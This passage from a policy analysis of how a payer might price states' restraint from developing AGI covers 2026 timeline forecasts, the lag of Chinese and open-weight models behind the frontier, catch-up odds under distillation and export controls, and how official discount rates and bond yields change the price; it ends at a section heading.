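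The blogger Zvi shares the forecasters' concerns but thinks they have gone too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he calls the direction of the change correct but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%, and he worries that people are treating a real possibility as the baseline. He also wonders why it took three people from METR to convince forecasters of what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting about themselves for months.

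Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, rejects the measurements behind most short forecasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can grade, while real research is messy. Naam reports that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI systems managing much shorter tasks than the charts imply. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time in real use grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's chart would predict. He uses little if any data from Anthropic, because he thinks the company has not released enough. Naam and METR are thus mostly describing different companies, and both could be right. If so, a state would need to ask which developer its forecast is about, since the leading developer determines when AGI arrives.

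Other forecasts are much later. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the panel's median date for AGI was 2050, with AGI defined as AI that outperforms a top-10% professional at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a human would cost. The institute's summary, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), adds that 2050 is the experts' date if AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance. Superforecasters gave 2047. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, six months before the METR report, so its members may have changed their views since.

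In late July 2026, the crowd forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, was that the "first general AI system" would arrive in October 2032. The definition includes a demanding conversation test and the ability to assemble a model car with a robot. The forecast for a "weakly general" system, which needs no robot, was August 2028. The dates are four years apart only because the definitions differ.

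AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed researchers who publish machine-learning papers on when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2022 survey, respondents gave this an even chance of happening by about 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047, thirteen years earlier. The 2023 survey does not reflect anything that has happened since 2025.

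Officials deciding whom to believe can look at forecasters' track records. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and reading "six months" in their statements as six to eighteen months would have worked well. These results are a reason to give slightly less weight to the 2050 median. However, forecasting benchmark scores over eighteen months differs from forecasting AGI, and Todd had himself argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility.

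Ministers also hear from company leaders more easily than they learn of survey results, and those leaders revise their dates too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told interviewers in December 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years away, and he has since moved his estimate to 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he admitted choosing some of his urgent language to make governments take the technology more seriously.

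### What the disagreement does to the price

The table applies the formula to each forecast, as if a government had adopted it, to show how much these differences would matter to a negotiator. Years are counted from 2026, the discount rate is 3.5%, and the two illustrative states are the same as before, with a prize of 100.

| Forecast | What has to arrive | Years away | Latecomer's price | Near-frontier state's price |
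|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | about 1 | 9 | 61 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Conversation, knowledge, coding and robot assembly | 6 | 37 | 81 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Every task done better and more cheaply | 21 | 42 | 48 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | Top-10% performance at 90% of non-physical work | 24 | 39 | 43 |

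The latecomer's price is nearly the same under the six-year and twenty-four-year forecasts because it peaks between them. A payer could therefore misjudge the latecomer's forecast by almost two decades and still make a roughly suitable offer. The offer would be badly wrong only if the latecomer's ministers privately believed the AI Futures Project's forecast, in which case they would accept about a quarter of it. The near-frontier state's price differs by nearly half between the six-year and twenty-four-year forecasts.

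### Researchers in Asia and North America

For a time, some direct evidence suggested that experts in different parts of the world expected AGI at very different dates. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, 352 researchers who had published at two leading conferences estimated when machines would outdo humans at every task. Those with first degrees from Asia gave a 50% chance of this within 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America gave the same chance within 74 years. If the two groups had advised two latecomers with identical laboratories, the formula would have given prices of 33 and about 7.5 respectively.

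The survey grouped people by where they had studied, and many of the Asian graduates were probably working in American laboratories, so the gap should not be read as a difference between governments. The headline date in the 2023 survey pools respondents from every region, so it does not show whether the gap has lasted. Seven years of faster progress may have closed it, or it may have been partly due to who happened to reply in 2016, when about four in five of those invited did not.

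### Working out what a government believes

A payer could try to infer a national forecast from four kinds of evidence, but none is reliable. Public statements depend on the audience. Hassabis wanted to rouse governments, von der Leyen wanted a flexible budget, and Trump wanted a grander name. Spending is harder to fake, but a state that builds data centres may just want cheaper AI services, as the AI+ targets suggest China does. Any AGI forecast reflected in bond prices is that of investors, not a cabinet. Surveys can measure expert opinion within a country, but ministers may never have heard of the experts.

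A government negotiating over restraint also has reasons to mislead others about when it expects AGI. It would profit by claiming a date close to the one at which the price of its restraint peaks, about thirteen years away for the latecomer and a little over three for the near-frontier state. A latecomer's delegation that sounded calm about AGI might be sincere, or it might have read the METR report and realised that sounding alarmed would cost it money.

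A government can sincerely hold several AGI forecasts at once, so looking for a single national one may be a mistake. A treasury projecting tax revenue for 2050 probably assumes that the economy will grow much as it has before, while the same country's security service may plan for AGI within two years because the consequences would be so severe. Both could agree that the chance of AGI by 2028 is one in ten and still plan differently, because the treasury's job is to describe the likely case and the security service's job is to prepare for the bad one. Other departments may disagree about the forecast itself, because one took its date from a company and another from a survey with a stricter definition of AGI.

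The price then depends on which part of a government is negotiating. If a latecomer's trade ministry expects AGI in twenty-four years, it would ask for 39, while its security council would settle for 9 if it expects AGI in one year. A cabinet that gave the two views equal weight would ask for about 24. The weights could change suddenly after a reshuffle or a month like November 2026.

A government's actions are better evidence of when it expects AGI than its words, if those actions would be wasteful under any other belief. A government that merged its rival laboratories, diverted electricity from industry to training runs and accepted the economic cost would show that it expected AGI soon. The AI Futures Project looked for roughly this pattern in China and did not find it. This suggests that the Chinese government had not staked its economy on AGI arriving before 2030, but it could also mean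 that the government had yet to make that decision or that outsiders had missed it.

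## Can a latecomer still catch up if AGI comes soon, or late?

A government that has chosen a forecast still has to judge whether it could reach the frontier in time. The first bracket of the pricing formula, 1 − e^(−T/k), gives its chance of doing so, which depends only on the ratio of the time it has, T, to the time it needs, k. A state that needs five years and has ten has the same 86% chance of reaching the frontier before AGI arrives as one that needs one year and has two.

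The bracket assigns no value to a state that arrives late, which is open to dispute. In one view of the race, pursuit, followers keep matching the leader some months later, as they have for several years, and they learn to copy AGI too. In the other, breakaway, the first developer to reach AGI uses it to pull ahead or to shut everyone else out. A state seven months behind loses little under pursuit but may lose everything under breakaway.

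### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, American companies have built every leading model since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The data end in December 2025.

Epoch AI also tracks open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It estimates that they have trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January 2026, up slightly from its earlier estimate of three months and 7 points. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also roughly 8 points apart, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. Points do not convert neatly to months because the frontier moves in jumps.

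Government testers have found gaps of a similar size. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged DeepSeek V4, a leading Chinese model, to be about eight months behind the US frontier in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was similar in overall capability to an OpenAI model from the previous December.

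Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer systems. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it on short tasks, and one released almost seven months before it on simulated attacks against whole networks. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. It warns that these results cover only cyber skills and do not predict whether open models will match the large jumps two closed models made in April 2026. Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's separate cyber index.

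Headlines have swung much more widely. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) after Kimi K3, released in July by the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding. But Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). By late November, the leading American model scored 65 points on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, and the leading Chinese model scored 47. The Chinese models had lost some ground when the index recently changed its method, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

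Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst's estimate of the gap after DeepSeek's September release, down from 15% earlier in the year. The release scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test, against 83.4 for an Anthropic model. But the last few points on a test may be the hardest to gain, so a 3% gap could still represent many months of work. Estimates in months are more useful to a minister who wants to know how long the country needs to catch up, and most of them fall between four and nine.

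Epoch's estimates may understate the American lead because they date models by public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out, and suggests adding about two months to the American lead.

A lag measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The time needed to catch up depends on how fast each is moving. If both move at the same speed, a seven-month lag never shrinks. To close it in two years, the follower would have to make 31 months of progress in 24, which means moving about 30% faster than the leader. China's gap has widened and narrowed since 2023, but it has not closed.

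### Why followers stay close

Following is cheaper than leading because researchers change jobs, talk to one another and publish much of what they learn. Even a bare announcement helps rivals see which line of research is worth funding. Epoch AI notes that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, and that several companies built reasoning models soon after OpenAI showed that they worked.

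Rivals can also learn directly from a released model through distillation. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, explains that a developer sends questions to one model and trains another on the answers. Developers often do this with their own models or with permission. Doing it against the owner's wishes lets a company acquire some of a rival's abilities for much less than the rival spent on them.

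The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation cuts China's lag behind the leading American laboratories by about 6.5 months, according to ChinaTalk. Those laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. Subtracting the 6.5 months leaves a gap close to the one Epoch observes. ChinaTalk's author thinks the total benefit of following is somewhat larger, partly because specialised training data that American companies buy at a premium is sold for less a few months later. On this estimate, China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it had no one to follow.

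ChinaTalk concedes that the evidence for the distillation figure is thin, but there is little doubt about the compute gap. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, who led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, has put the American advantage at 10 to 100 times. A sixteenfold gap is at the lower end of that range.

American developers are trying to close this route. They hide their models' full reasoning and look for patterns of use that suggest copying. Anthropic says early evidence shows a fall of 90% to 99% in the data that distillers can harvest, and OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Both companies assessed their own defences, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round them. Resellers in China already sell access to Claude through foreign proxies. When a model writes software,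 the customer still sees the code and the steps the model took, and a rival can run tests to see which code works.

### Three states and the time they need

China has the shortest catch-up time of any follower. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China's strong engineers and plentiful electricity do not make up for its shortage of advanced chips and memory. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips but does not fix the shortage. Few emigrant researchers have returned. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* adds that more of China's top graduates now stay to work in China, so the country may be keeping new talent without regaining those who left.

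A two-year catch-up time is probably optimistic for China, since it assumes a 30% speed advantage that China has not yet shown. An American slowdown could have the same effect as that advantage.

Middle powers would start much further back. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries outside the United States and China pool their chips, researchers and data. Its figures for October 2025 show the need for this. The United States had computing power equivalent to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China 231,000, and the other six G7 members 79,000 combined.

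Their plan relies heavily on European construction. The Jupiter supercomputer in Germany already has 24,000 chips, and the European Union intends to have five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027. On that timetable, the main machines would arrive about two years after the proposal, and the partners would still have to assemble a team and train several generations of models. Matching the leaders would also become more expensive. The memo projects that the cost of the leading computing cluster will rise from $3 billion in 2025 to $20.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading training run from $0.5 billion to $6.6 billion. The memo includes Epoch's warning that the method behind these figures is unreliable, and some industry forecasts are far higher.

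Researchers may be easier to find than machines. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, though persuading them to move would be harder. The partnership would also depend on American chips, so Washington could delay it by withholding export licences. The memo argues for building the partnership, so its outlook is naturally hopeful. Five years seems a reasonable guess for catching up if governments commit the money, but it could easily take ten.

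A small state acting alone has the weakest prospects. For a country with a yearly output of $500 billion, the projected 2028 cluster and one training run would together cost over 5% of a year's output, and the country would soon need a larger cluster. Abecassis and colleagues think no single middle power could sustain such a programme without something like a war economy. No evidence supports a precise figure, so the table uses thirty years to represent a slim but real chance. The table shows the first bracket of the formula, which is the chance of reaching the frontier before AGI arrives.

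| State | Assumed catch-up time | AGI in 1 year | AGI in 3 years | AGI in 10 years | AGI in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2 years | 39% | 78% | 99% | over 99% |
| Middle powers, pooled | 5 years | 18% | 45% | 86% | over 99% |
| Small state alone | 30 years | 3% | 10% | 28% | 63% |

Pooling matters most for mid-range AGI timelines. If AGI is ten years away and the discount rate is 3.5%, a small state alone would accept 20 for its restraint, while a member of the partnership would want 61 if it counted the shared AGI as fully its own. A payer therefore has a reason to approach middle powers before they combine. If AGI is a year away, the partnership will still be in the early stages of construction, and its members' prices stay low.

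### How a short timeline could close the window

The main argument that a leader could pull away is that AI may soon do much of the work of improving AI. A leader whose models speed up its own research would produce better models sooner, and those would speed up the research again. Abecassis and colleagues expect that once AI systems match top experts at AI research, the gap between the leader and anyone close behind will probably grow.

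Suppose a follower is seven months behind when the leader doubles its speed, and the follower's own speed doesn't change. A year later, the leader has made 24 months' worth of progress at the old speed, and the follower has made 12. The leader passed the follower's present position nine and a half months ago, so by that measure the gap has grown by only two and a half months. But the follower now needs 19 months to reach the leader's present position, and by then the leader will be even further ahead.

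The outcome changes if the follower's research speeds up too. Seven months after the leader, it might have models good enough to double its own pace. The lag would then stay at seven months, but the gap in ability would be twice as large as before. Whether a follower can do this depends largely on chips, because automated researchers need computing power both to run and to do experiments. With a sixteenth of the leader's chip supply, China might have an equally good automated researcher but be able to run far fewer copies of it.

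Chips alone give a modest lead. If a sixteenfold advantage gives a lead of about 13 months, each doubling adds a little over three, so a 32-fold American advantage would add only about three months more. For the leaders to break away, automated research would also have to speed up their progress, and the evidence that it does comes mainly from the developers. Outsiders cannot check most of METR's report on Anthropic, and Naam's data from OpenAI point to much slower gains. Employees' own estimates of the speed-up are weak evidence too, since people do not always judge their own productivity well. A latecomer's minister could reasonably believe that automated research has begun to help the leaders but doubt that it has yet made them impossible to catch.

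Leaders could also deprive followers of answers to copy by no longer releasing their best models, or by offering them only to selected users. ChinaTalk estimates that if American companies held models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of new material, leaving the true gap about as wide as before and perhaps wider. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press developers not to publish the weights of models that others could turn into weapons. AISI's findings give the agencies a reason, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards.

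Export controls are another barrier, and they matter more if AGI is near. Only the Dutch company ASML has managed to make the extreme ultraviolet machines that the best chips require. The AI Futures Project expected China to need many years to match them, too long to make a difference by 2027. If AGI is three years away, China must therefore rely mostly on chips it can buy, smuggle or rent, but in twenty years it may well have its own.

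The new American limits on renting chips abroad may already be having an effect. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases because it lacks advanced chips, and Tom's Hardware says the Chinese lag could grow to nine months if better defences against distillation also hold. DeepSeek is moving some of its work to Huawei's chips in response. Anthropic, which expects transformative AI by 2028, says the controls have held China back and wants governments to tighten them. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, but Chinese engineers also say chips are their main problem, and Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese laboratories were held back by limited computing power and capital.

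### What pursuit and breakaway do to the price

Under pursuit, a state can build AGI after another state has and still win the prize. The formula can include this as a grace period, g, the number of years after the first AGI in which a follower's own AGI still brings the full benefit. The first bracket becomes 1 − e^(−(T+g)/k). If AGI is three years away, a five-year grace period raises the chance of success from 26% to 55% for the latecomer with a catch-up time of ten years. At a discount rate of 3.5%, its price of restraint rises from 23 to about 48, allowing for the later date at which it might win the prize.

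Breakaway has the opposite effect. If automated research puts the leader out of reach a year before AGI arrives, the latecomer has two years instead of three, its chance falls to 18%, and its price falls to 16. A state that expects this would accept less for its restraint, although it may regard the breakaway itself as a catastrophe.

The prize is also smaller under pursuit, because more states end up with AGI. If it is a third of the prize under breakaway, the latecomer's price is about 16 in both cases, because its better chance of catching up under pursuit offsets the smaller prize. A near-frontier state with a catch-up time of one year would ask about 30 under pursuit and 78 under breakaway. At least when AGI is close, the argument over automated research therefore matters far more when the payer is negotiating with China than with a small country.

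### Using a model and being able to build one

A country can use nearly the best AI in the world without being any closer to building it. Its hospitals might run an open-weight model four months behind the frontier, while its own engineers would need thirty years to build one as good. The lag of open-weight models measures how soon users worldwide can get a given ability, but it is a poor measure of how long a country that only downloads the models would take to catch up. Users depend on others to build new models and keep releasing them.

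If good foreign models remain cheap and freely available, a small state that relies on them instead of building its own gives up mainly independence. But suppliers can cut off access to models they host, and Abecassis and colleagues point out that even downloadable models may carry legal limits, such as the ban on most military uses in Meta's Llama licence.

A model stored on a country's own machines is harder to take back. AISI lists this among the benefits of open weights, since the provider cannot change or withdraw them. A latecomer would probably accept less money for its restraint if the payer also gave it the weights of a strong model to keep and promised newer ones. But the payer would then lose its easiest way of punishing a recipient that broke the agreement, and the recipient could distil the model.

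## What discount rate should be attributed to a state?

The last unknown in the pricing formula is the discount rate, and no government seems to have published one for giving up AGI. A payer could use the rate that the state's treasury prescribes for projects such as roads and hospitals, derive one from the interest the state pays on its debt, or ask its citizens how patient they are. These methods measure different things, so they can produce very different rates. The state's leaders may also care less about the distant future than any of these rates would suggest.

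### The rates that treasuries prescribe

Officials use a social discount rate to compare the costs and benefits of public projects that fall in different years. The British Treasury builds its rate from the Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + μg + L

Here δ is pure impatience, the preference for having something now simply because it is sooner. g is the expected yearly growth in consumption per person, and μ measures how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. If μ is 1, a person whose income rises by 1% values an extra pound about 1% less. L is an allowance for catastrophic and other risks that project appraisals usually leave out. HM Treasury's *Discounting* guidance (February 2026) puts δ at 0.5%, μ at 1, g at 2% and L at 1%, which gives 3.5%.

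Growth accounts for 2 of those 3.5 points, so the rate mostly reflects a forecast that people will be richer and need the money less. A government that expected its economy to stagnate would arrive at 1.5%, however impatient its ministers were, and one that expected AGI to speed up growth might arrive at a much higher rate.

The February guidance lowers the rate for distant years, to 3% after year 30 and 2.5% after year 75, because the right rate is uncertain. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 1% or 6%. A gain of 100 in ten years is then worth 90 or 55 today, an average of 73, which matches a single rate of 3.2%. A gain of 100 in a hundred years is worth 37 or almost nothing today, an average of 19, which matches a rate of 1.7%. Few forecasts put AGI more than thirty years away, so the rate for the first thirty years matters most to the price of restraint.

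The Treasury had used 3.5% since 2003. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report the Treasury commissioned, recommended changing most of the values behind it. They cut expected growth to 1.5%, since the old figure was an average for 1949 to 1999, and raised μ to 1.25. They kept pure impatience at 0.5%, although they found few good estimates of it. They subtracted half a point for rare disasters, because people would badly need their savings in a war or a deep slump, which is a reason to value the future more. The result, 0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5%, is 1.875%. They rounded it up to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, a survey of stakeholders and foreign practice.

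They added 1% to this for risk, because most public projects bring the most benefit when the economy is doing well and people need it least. This gave a headline rate of 3%, which Chancellor John Healey adopted in the October Budget. Ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part (University of York, 2026), and promised to review the rate every five years. If AGI is ten years away, the cut from 3.5% to 3% raises the latecomer's price only from 44.5 to 46.8.

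Applying even the new rate to AGI would go against the reviewers' advice. Freeman and Groom consider transformational projects too complex for a standard rate, partly because such projects may change the growth of the whole economy, and recommend analysing the effects on people's welfare directly. The standard rate helps officials choose between projects such as a hospital and a railway within a fixed budget. A country deciding whether to give up AGI has no such budget and nothing similar to compare it with.

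Their advice on insurance may fit AGI better. They recommend 1.5% for projects that are useful mainly in a disaster, such as pandemic preparations or wartime protection. A government that wants its own AGI in order to sell services abroad has a case for 3%, while one that wants protection from a dominant rival has a case for 1.5%. The latecomer would ask 46.8 at 3% and 54.4 at 1.5%, so the price might be higher if the defence ministry negotiated.

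Other governments prescribe rates from about 2% to 8%, as Freeman and Groom show in the technical annexes to their review. The last column of the table gives the price the illustrative latecomer would ask at each rate, with AGI ten years away. All the rates except Germany's are real, meaning they apply to values adjusted for inflation.

| Government | Official rate | Main basis | Latecomer's price |
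|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3% | Welfare | 46.8 |
| France | 3.2% | Welfare | 45.9 |
| Sweden | 3.5% | Welfare | 44.5 |
| Netherlands | 2.8% | Investors' returns | 47.8 |
| Norway | 4% | Investors' returns | 42.4 |
| Australia | 7% | Investors' returns | 31.4 |
| Canada | 3% or 7% | Welfare or investors' returns | 46.8 or 31.4 |
| New Zealand | 2% or 8% | Welfare or investors' returns | 51.8 or 28.4 |
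| United States | 3% or 7% | Mainly investors' returns | 46.8 or 31.4 |
| Germany | 1.2% before inflation | Investors' returns | about 68 if inflation is 2% |

The American rates come from Circular A-4, the White House's instructions for analysing regulations. In 2023 the Biden administration replaced them with a single rate of 2%, and its revised Circular A-94, which covers federal grants, allowed another 1.1 percentage points for risk. President Trump's 2025 order on deregulation revoked the new A-4 and restored the September 2003 version. Freeman and Groom treat the order as also cancelling the new A-94, but the passage they quote names only A-4, so the status of A-94 is less clear. The 3% figure is the average real yield on long-term government debt over the thirty years before 2003, so American officials are using data from before 1975 and none from after 2003.

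The 7% rate is roughly what private investment used to earn before tax. The circular applies it to policies that displace such investment, and applies the 3% rate to policies that displace household consumption. The distinction also matters to a state that accepts payment for restraint. If the latecomer receives 31 today and invests it in ports and power stations that return 7% a year, it will have 63 after ten years, the expected value of the 63% chance at a prize of 100 that it gave up. If its best investments return only 3%, it needs 47 today to reach the same amount. A poor country with excellent projects and too little capital could reasonably accept less than a rich one.

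Freeman and Groom's comparison covers national governments in North America, Europe and Australasia, so it includes no rate for China, India or the European Commission. A payer would have to look for those rates in their planners' manuals. China's rate matters most because China is the closest follower.

A country's official rate can also change a lot while its people stay much the same. The British Treasury set 8% in 1967 for the nationalised industries and 10% in 1969, partly because a devaluation had put pressure on the country's resources. It used 5% for public services from 1982 and 6% by the end of the decade. The latecomer would have asked 23 at the 1969 rate, half what it would ask at the present rate. Freeman and Groom note that particular individuals have done much to shape practice in each country, and they doubt that the choice can ever be purely scientific.

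Britain also uses several rates at once. Officials discount public pensions at 1.7% above consumer price inflation and compensation for injuries at 0.5%. An evaluation for the state-owned British Business Bank used the old 3.5% rate for social value, 1.5% for the cost of public money, and 14.1% for the cost of private money, which it took from the returns of venture capital funds. For the latecomer, these three rates would give prices of 44.5, 54.4 and 15. A national AI laboratory somewhat resembles a venture investment, but much of the risk in such investments is the chance of failure, and the first bracket of the pricing formula already includes the chance that the state never reaches the frontier. Adding a premium for failure to the discount rate would count the same risk twice.

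### What lenders charge

If a state can borrow freely, its borrowing cost is a reasonable discount rate for safe gains, however patient or impatient its ministers are. A state that pays 2% a year above inflation on ten-year debt can borrow 100 today against a certain gain of 122 in ten years, so it would be foolish to sell that gain for 70.

When Healey delivered his Budget on 28 October, Britain's ten-year bonds yielded 5.33% and its two-year bonds 4.94%, according to The Business Times' *UK finance minister vows to keep fiscal position stable through economic storms* (2026). These are nominal yields, which need correcting because lenders will lose part of them to inflation. The real yield is (1 + nominal yield) / (1 + expected inflation) − 1. If lenders expect inflation of 3% a year, the ten-year real yield is about 2.3%, and if they expect 2%, it is about 3.3%.

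Britain also sells index-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, so their market yield is a real yield. In June 2026 it was 1.7% for ten-year bonds, 2.2% for twenty- and thirty-year bonds, and 2.0% for forty-year bonds. The bonds follow the retail price index, which has usually risen faster than consumer prices, so the real yield measured against consumer prices may be somewhat higher. Freeman and Groom think such adjustments are falsely precise because yields move daily, and they settle on about 2%.

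Nominal and real yields are easy to confuse. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a November 2026 discussion among health economists, Hayden Holmes compares the Treasury's new 3% with a five-year bond yield of around 5% and calls the contrast interesting. Most of the gap disappears once inflation is subtracted from the bond yield. A payer that confused the two yields when pricing restraint would get a badly wrong answer. If AGI is ten years away, the latecomer's price is 37 at the nominal yield of 5.33% and 53 at the real yield of 1.7%.

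Default risk pushes yields up. If lenders think a government has a 2% chance of defaulting each year, and expect to lose half their money if it does, they will want about one extra percentage point. That point covers their expected losses and has little to do with how the government values the future. Currency risk has a similar effect. Lenders who expect a currency to fall by 4% a year against the dollar will want about four points more to hold bonds in it. A state can avoid this extra yield by borrowing in dollars, but then it carries the exchange risk itself.

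Capital controls push yields down because citizens who can't move their savings abroad have fewer places to put their money and will lend to the state for less. Large central-bank purchases of government debt have much the same effect. Freeman and Groom name such purchases among the reasons why real yields on British bonds were far below the official rate for years. They suggest that the Treasury should review its rate early if real yields stay negative for a sustained period. A payer that used a negative yield as the state's discount rate would conclude that the state preferred a gain in ten years to the same gain today. At −1%, the latecomer's price would be 70, which is more than its 63% chance of winning the prize would be worth without any discounting.

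Even an undistorted real yield only reflects the return on a safe asset, and a share in AGI is far from safe. Adding the British risk allowance of one percentage point, or the French allowance of two, brings the figure closer to the official discount rates. For a rich state with open capital markets, the best starting point is probably the real yield on debt of the right maturity plus one or two points, which usually comes to between 3% and 4%.

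### Asking people how patient they are

Researchers can also measure patience by asking people to choose between money now and more money later. Someone who is equally happy with £100 now or £150 in five years is discounting at about 8% a year. Economists have offered people choices like this in many countries, sometimes with real money.

These survey answers are hard to convert into a discount rate for a state. People who are behind on rent will take the £100 now, as will people who doubt that the researchers will return with the £150. People who expect high inflation will ask for more later to keep up with prices. All three are more common in poor or badly governed countries, so a survey could make citizens there look impatient when they are mostly short of cash or have good reason to be distrustful.

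Patience also depends on what people are waiting for. Holmes points out that people easily choose between £100 now and £100 in five years, but that nobody can save up health the same way. Many would accept slightly worse health today to be healthier in old age. National independence, which may be a large part of the prize, is like health in that a country cannot save it up for later.

The Treasury's February guidance gave health a separate discount rate of 1.5%. Freeman and Groom prefer a single rate for everything, with the value of health rising by perhaps 2% a year as people get richer, which has almost the same effect. If the value of independence also rises by 2% a year while the state waits for it, a 3% discount rate works like a 1% one, and the latecomer's price with AGI ten years away rises from 46.8 to 57.2.

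Surveys of pure patience would measure only δ, the first term of the Ramsey rule. If two countries both have a δ of 0.5% and a μ of 1.25, but one expects growth of 1.5% a year and the other 5%, the rule gives discount rates of 2.4% and 6.75%, before any allowance for risk. The faster-growing country would accept much less today in place of a distant benefit, although its people are just as patient.

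### Whether the United States and China change places

Official discount rates and bond yields might rank the United States and China in opposite orders. A planner applying the Ramsey rule in a country used to fast growth would get a high rate, which would make China look impatient. China's bond yields could make it look patient, because capital controls keep most household savings inside the country and state-owned banks buy much of the government's debt. Checking whether the order reverses would require the rate that Chinese planners now use, and real yields on bonds of the same maturity in both countries in the same month.

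A reversal could badly mislead a payer. Suppose, for illustration, that China's planners used a 7% discount rate while its bonds yielded 1% after inflation, and that the American planning rate and bond yield were both 3%. Give both countries a catch-up time of two years and put AGI ten years away. The American price is then 74, while China's is 49 by its official rate and 90 by its bond yield. A payer that trusted the official rate would think China the cheaper of the two and might offer it 55. If China really valued the future as its bond yields implied, it would refuse, and the payer might wrongly conclude that no deal was possible. If China really used its official rate, a payer that trusted the yields could pay almost twice what it needed to. With AGI three years away, the two Chinese prices are 63 and 75, so the mistake would be much smaller.

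Neither figure measures how China's leaders weigh the future, since one depends on growth forecasts and the other on rules about where people may put their savings. A payer could learn more by offering a choice between 50 now and 80 in ten years for the same promise. A state that discounts at less than 4.7% would do better to wait, and one that discounts at more should take the 50. With real money at stake, the state would have less reason to misstate its rate than if the payer simply asked. But it might take the 50 only because it did not trust the payer to deliver the 80, a problem that also affects surveys of individuals.

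### One state at 3% and at 7%

The United States has two official discount rates in force, so a state that copied US guidance could justify using either one to a payer. The table gives the formula's results at both rates, assuming the near-frontier state needs one year to catch up and the latecomer needs ten.

| State | Discount rate | AGI in 3 years | AGI in 10 years | AGI in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
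| Near the frontier | 3% | 86.8 | 74.1 | 40.7 |
| Near the frontier | 7% | 77.0 | 49.7 | 12.2 |
| Latecomer | 3% | 23.7 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| Latecomer | 7% | 21.0 | 31.4 | 11.6 |

As with the rates compared earlier, the choice matters far more when AGI is distant. A latecomer that expects AGI in ten years would naturally argue for the 3% rate and the payer for the 7% rate, and both could cite the same American circular.

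News that AGI is expected sooner can lower the latecomer's price for restraint at one discount rate and raise it at another. A finance ministry with both rates on file could therefore cite the one that raises the price and truthfully tell the payer that the news had made its restraint more expensive, even if its real valuation had fallen.

The gap between the two figures narrows if the payer spreads the money out. If AGI is ten years away and the payer makes equal yearly payments until it arrives, the latecomer would want 5.4 a year at 3% and 4.4 at 7%. These amounts differ by less than a fifth because a state that discounts the prize heavily also discounts the later instalments. Equal instalments would therefore suit two sides that cannot agree on a rate, but they would leave the latecomer dependent on the payer for ten years.

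If the payer handed over the full payment on the day AGI arrived, the latecomer would want 63 whether it discounted at 3% or 7%, because discounting would shrink the payment and the prize by the same proportion. But the latecomer would have to trust a payer that might by then have AGI and little further need for its cooperation.

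## Does expecting AGI change the discount rate itself?

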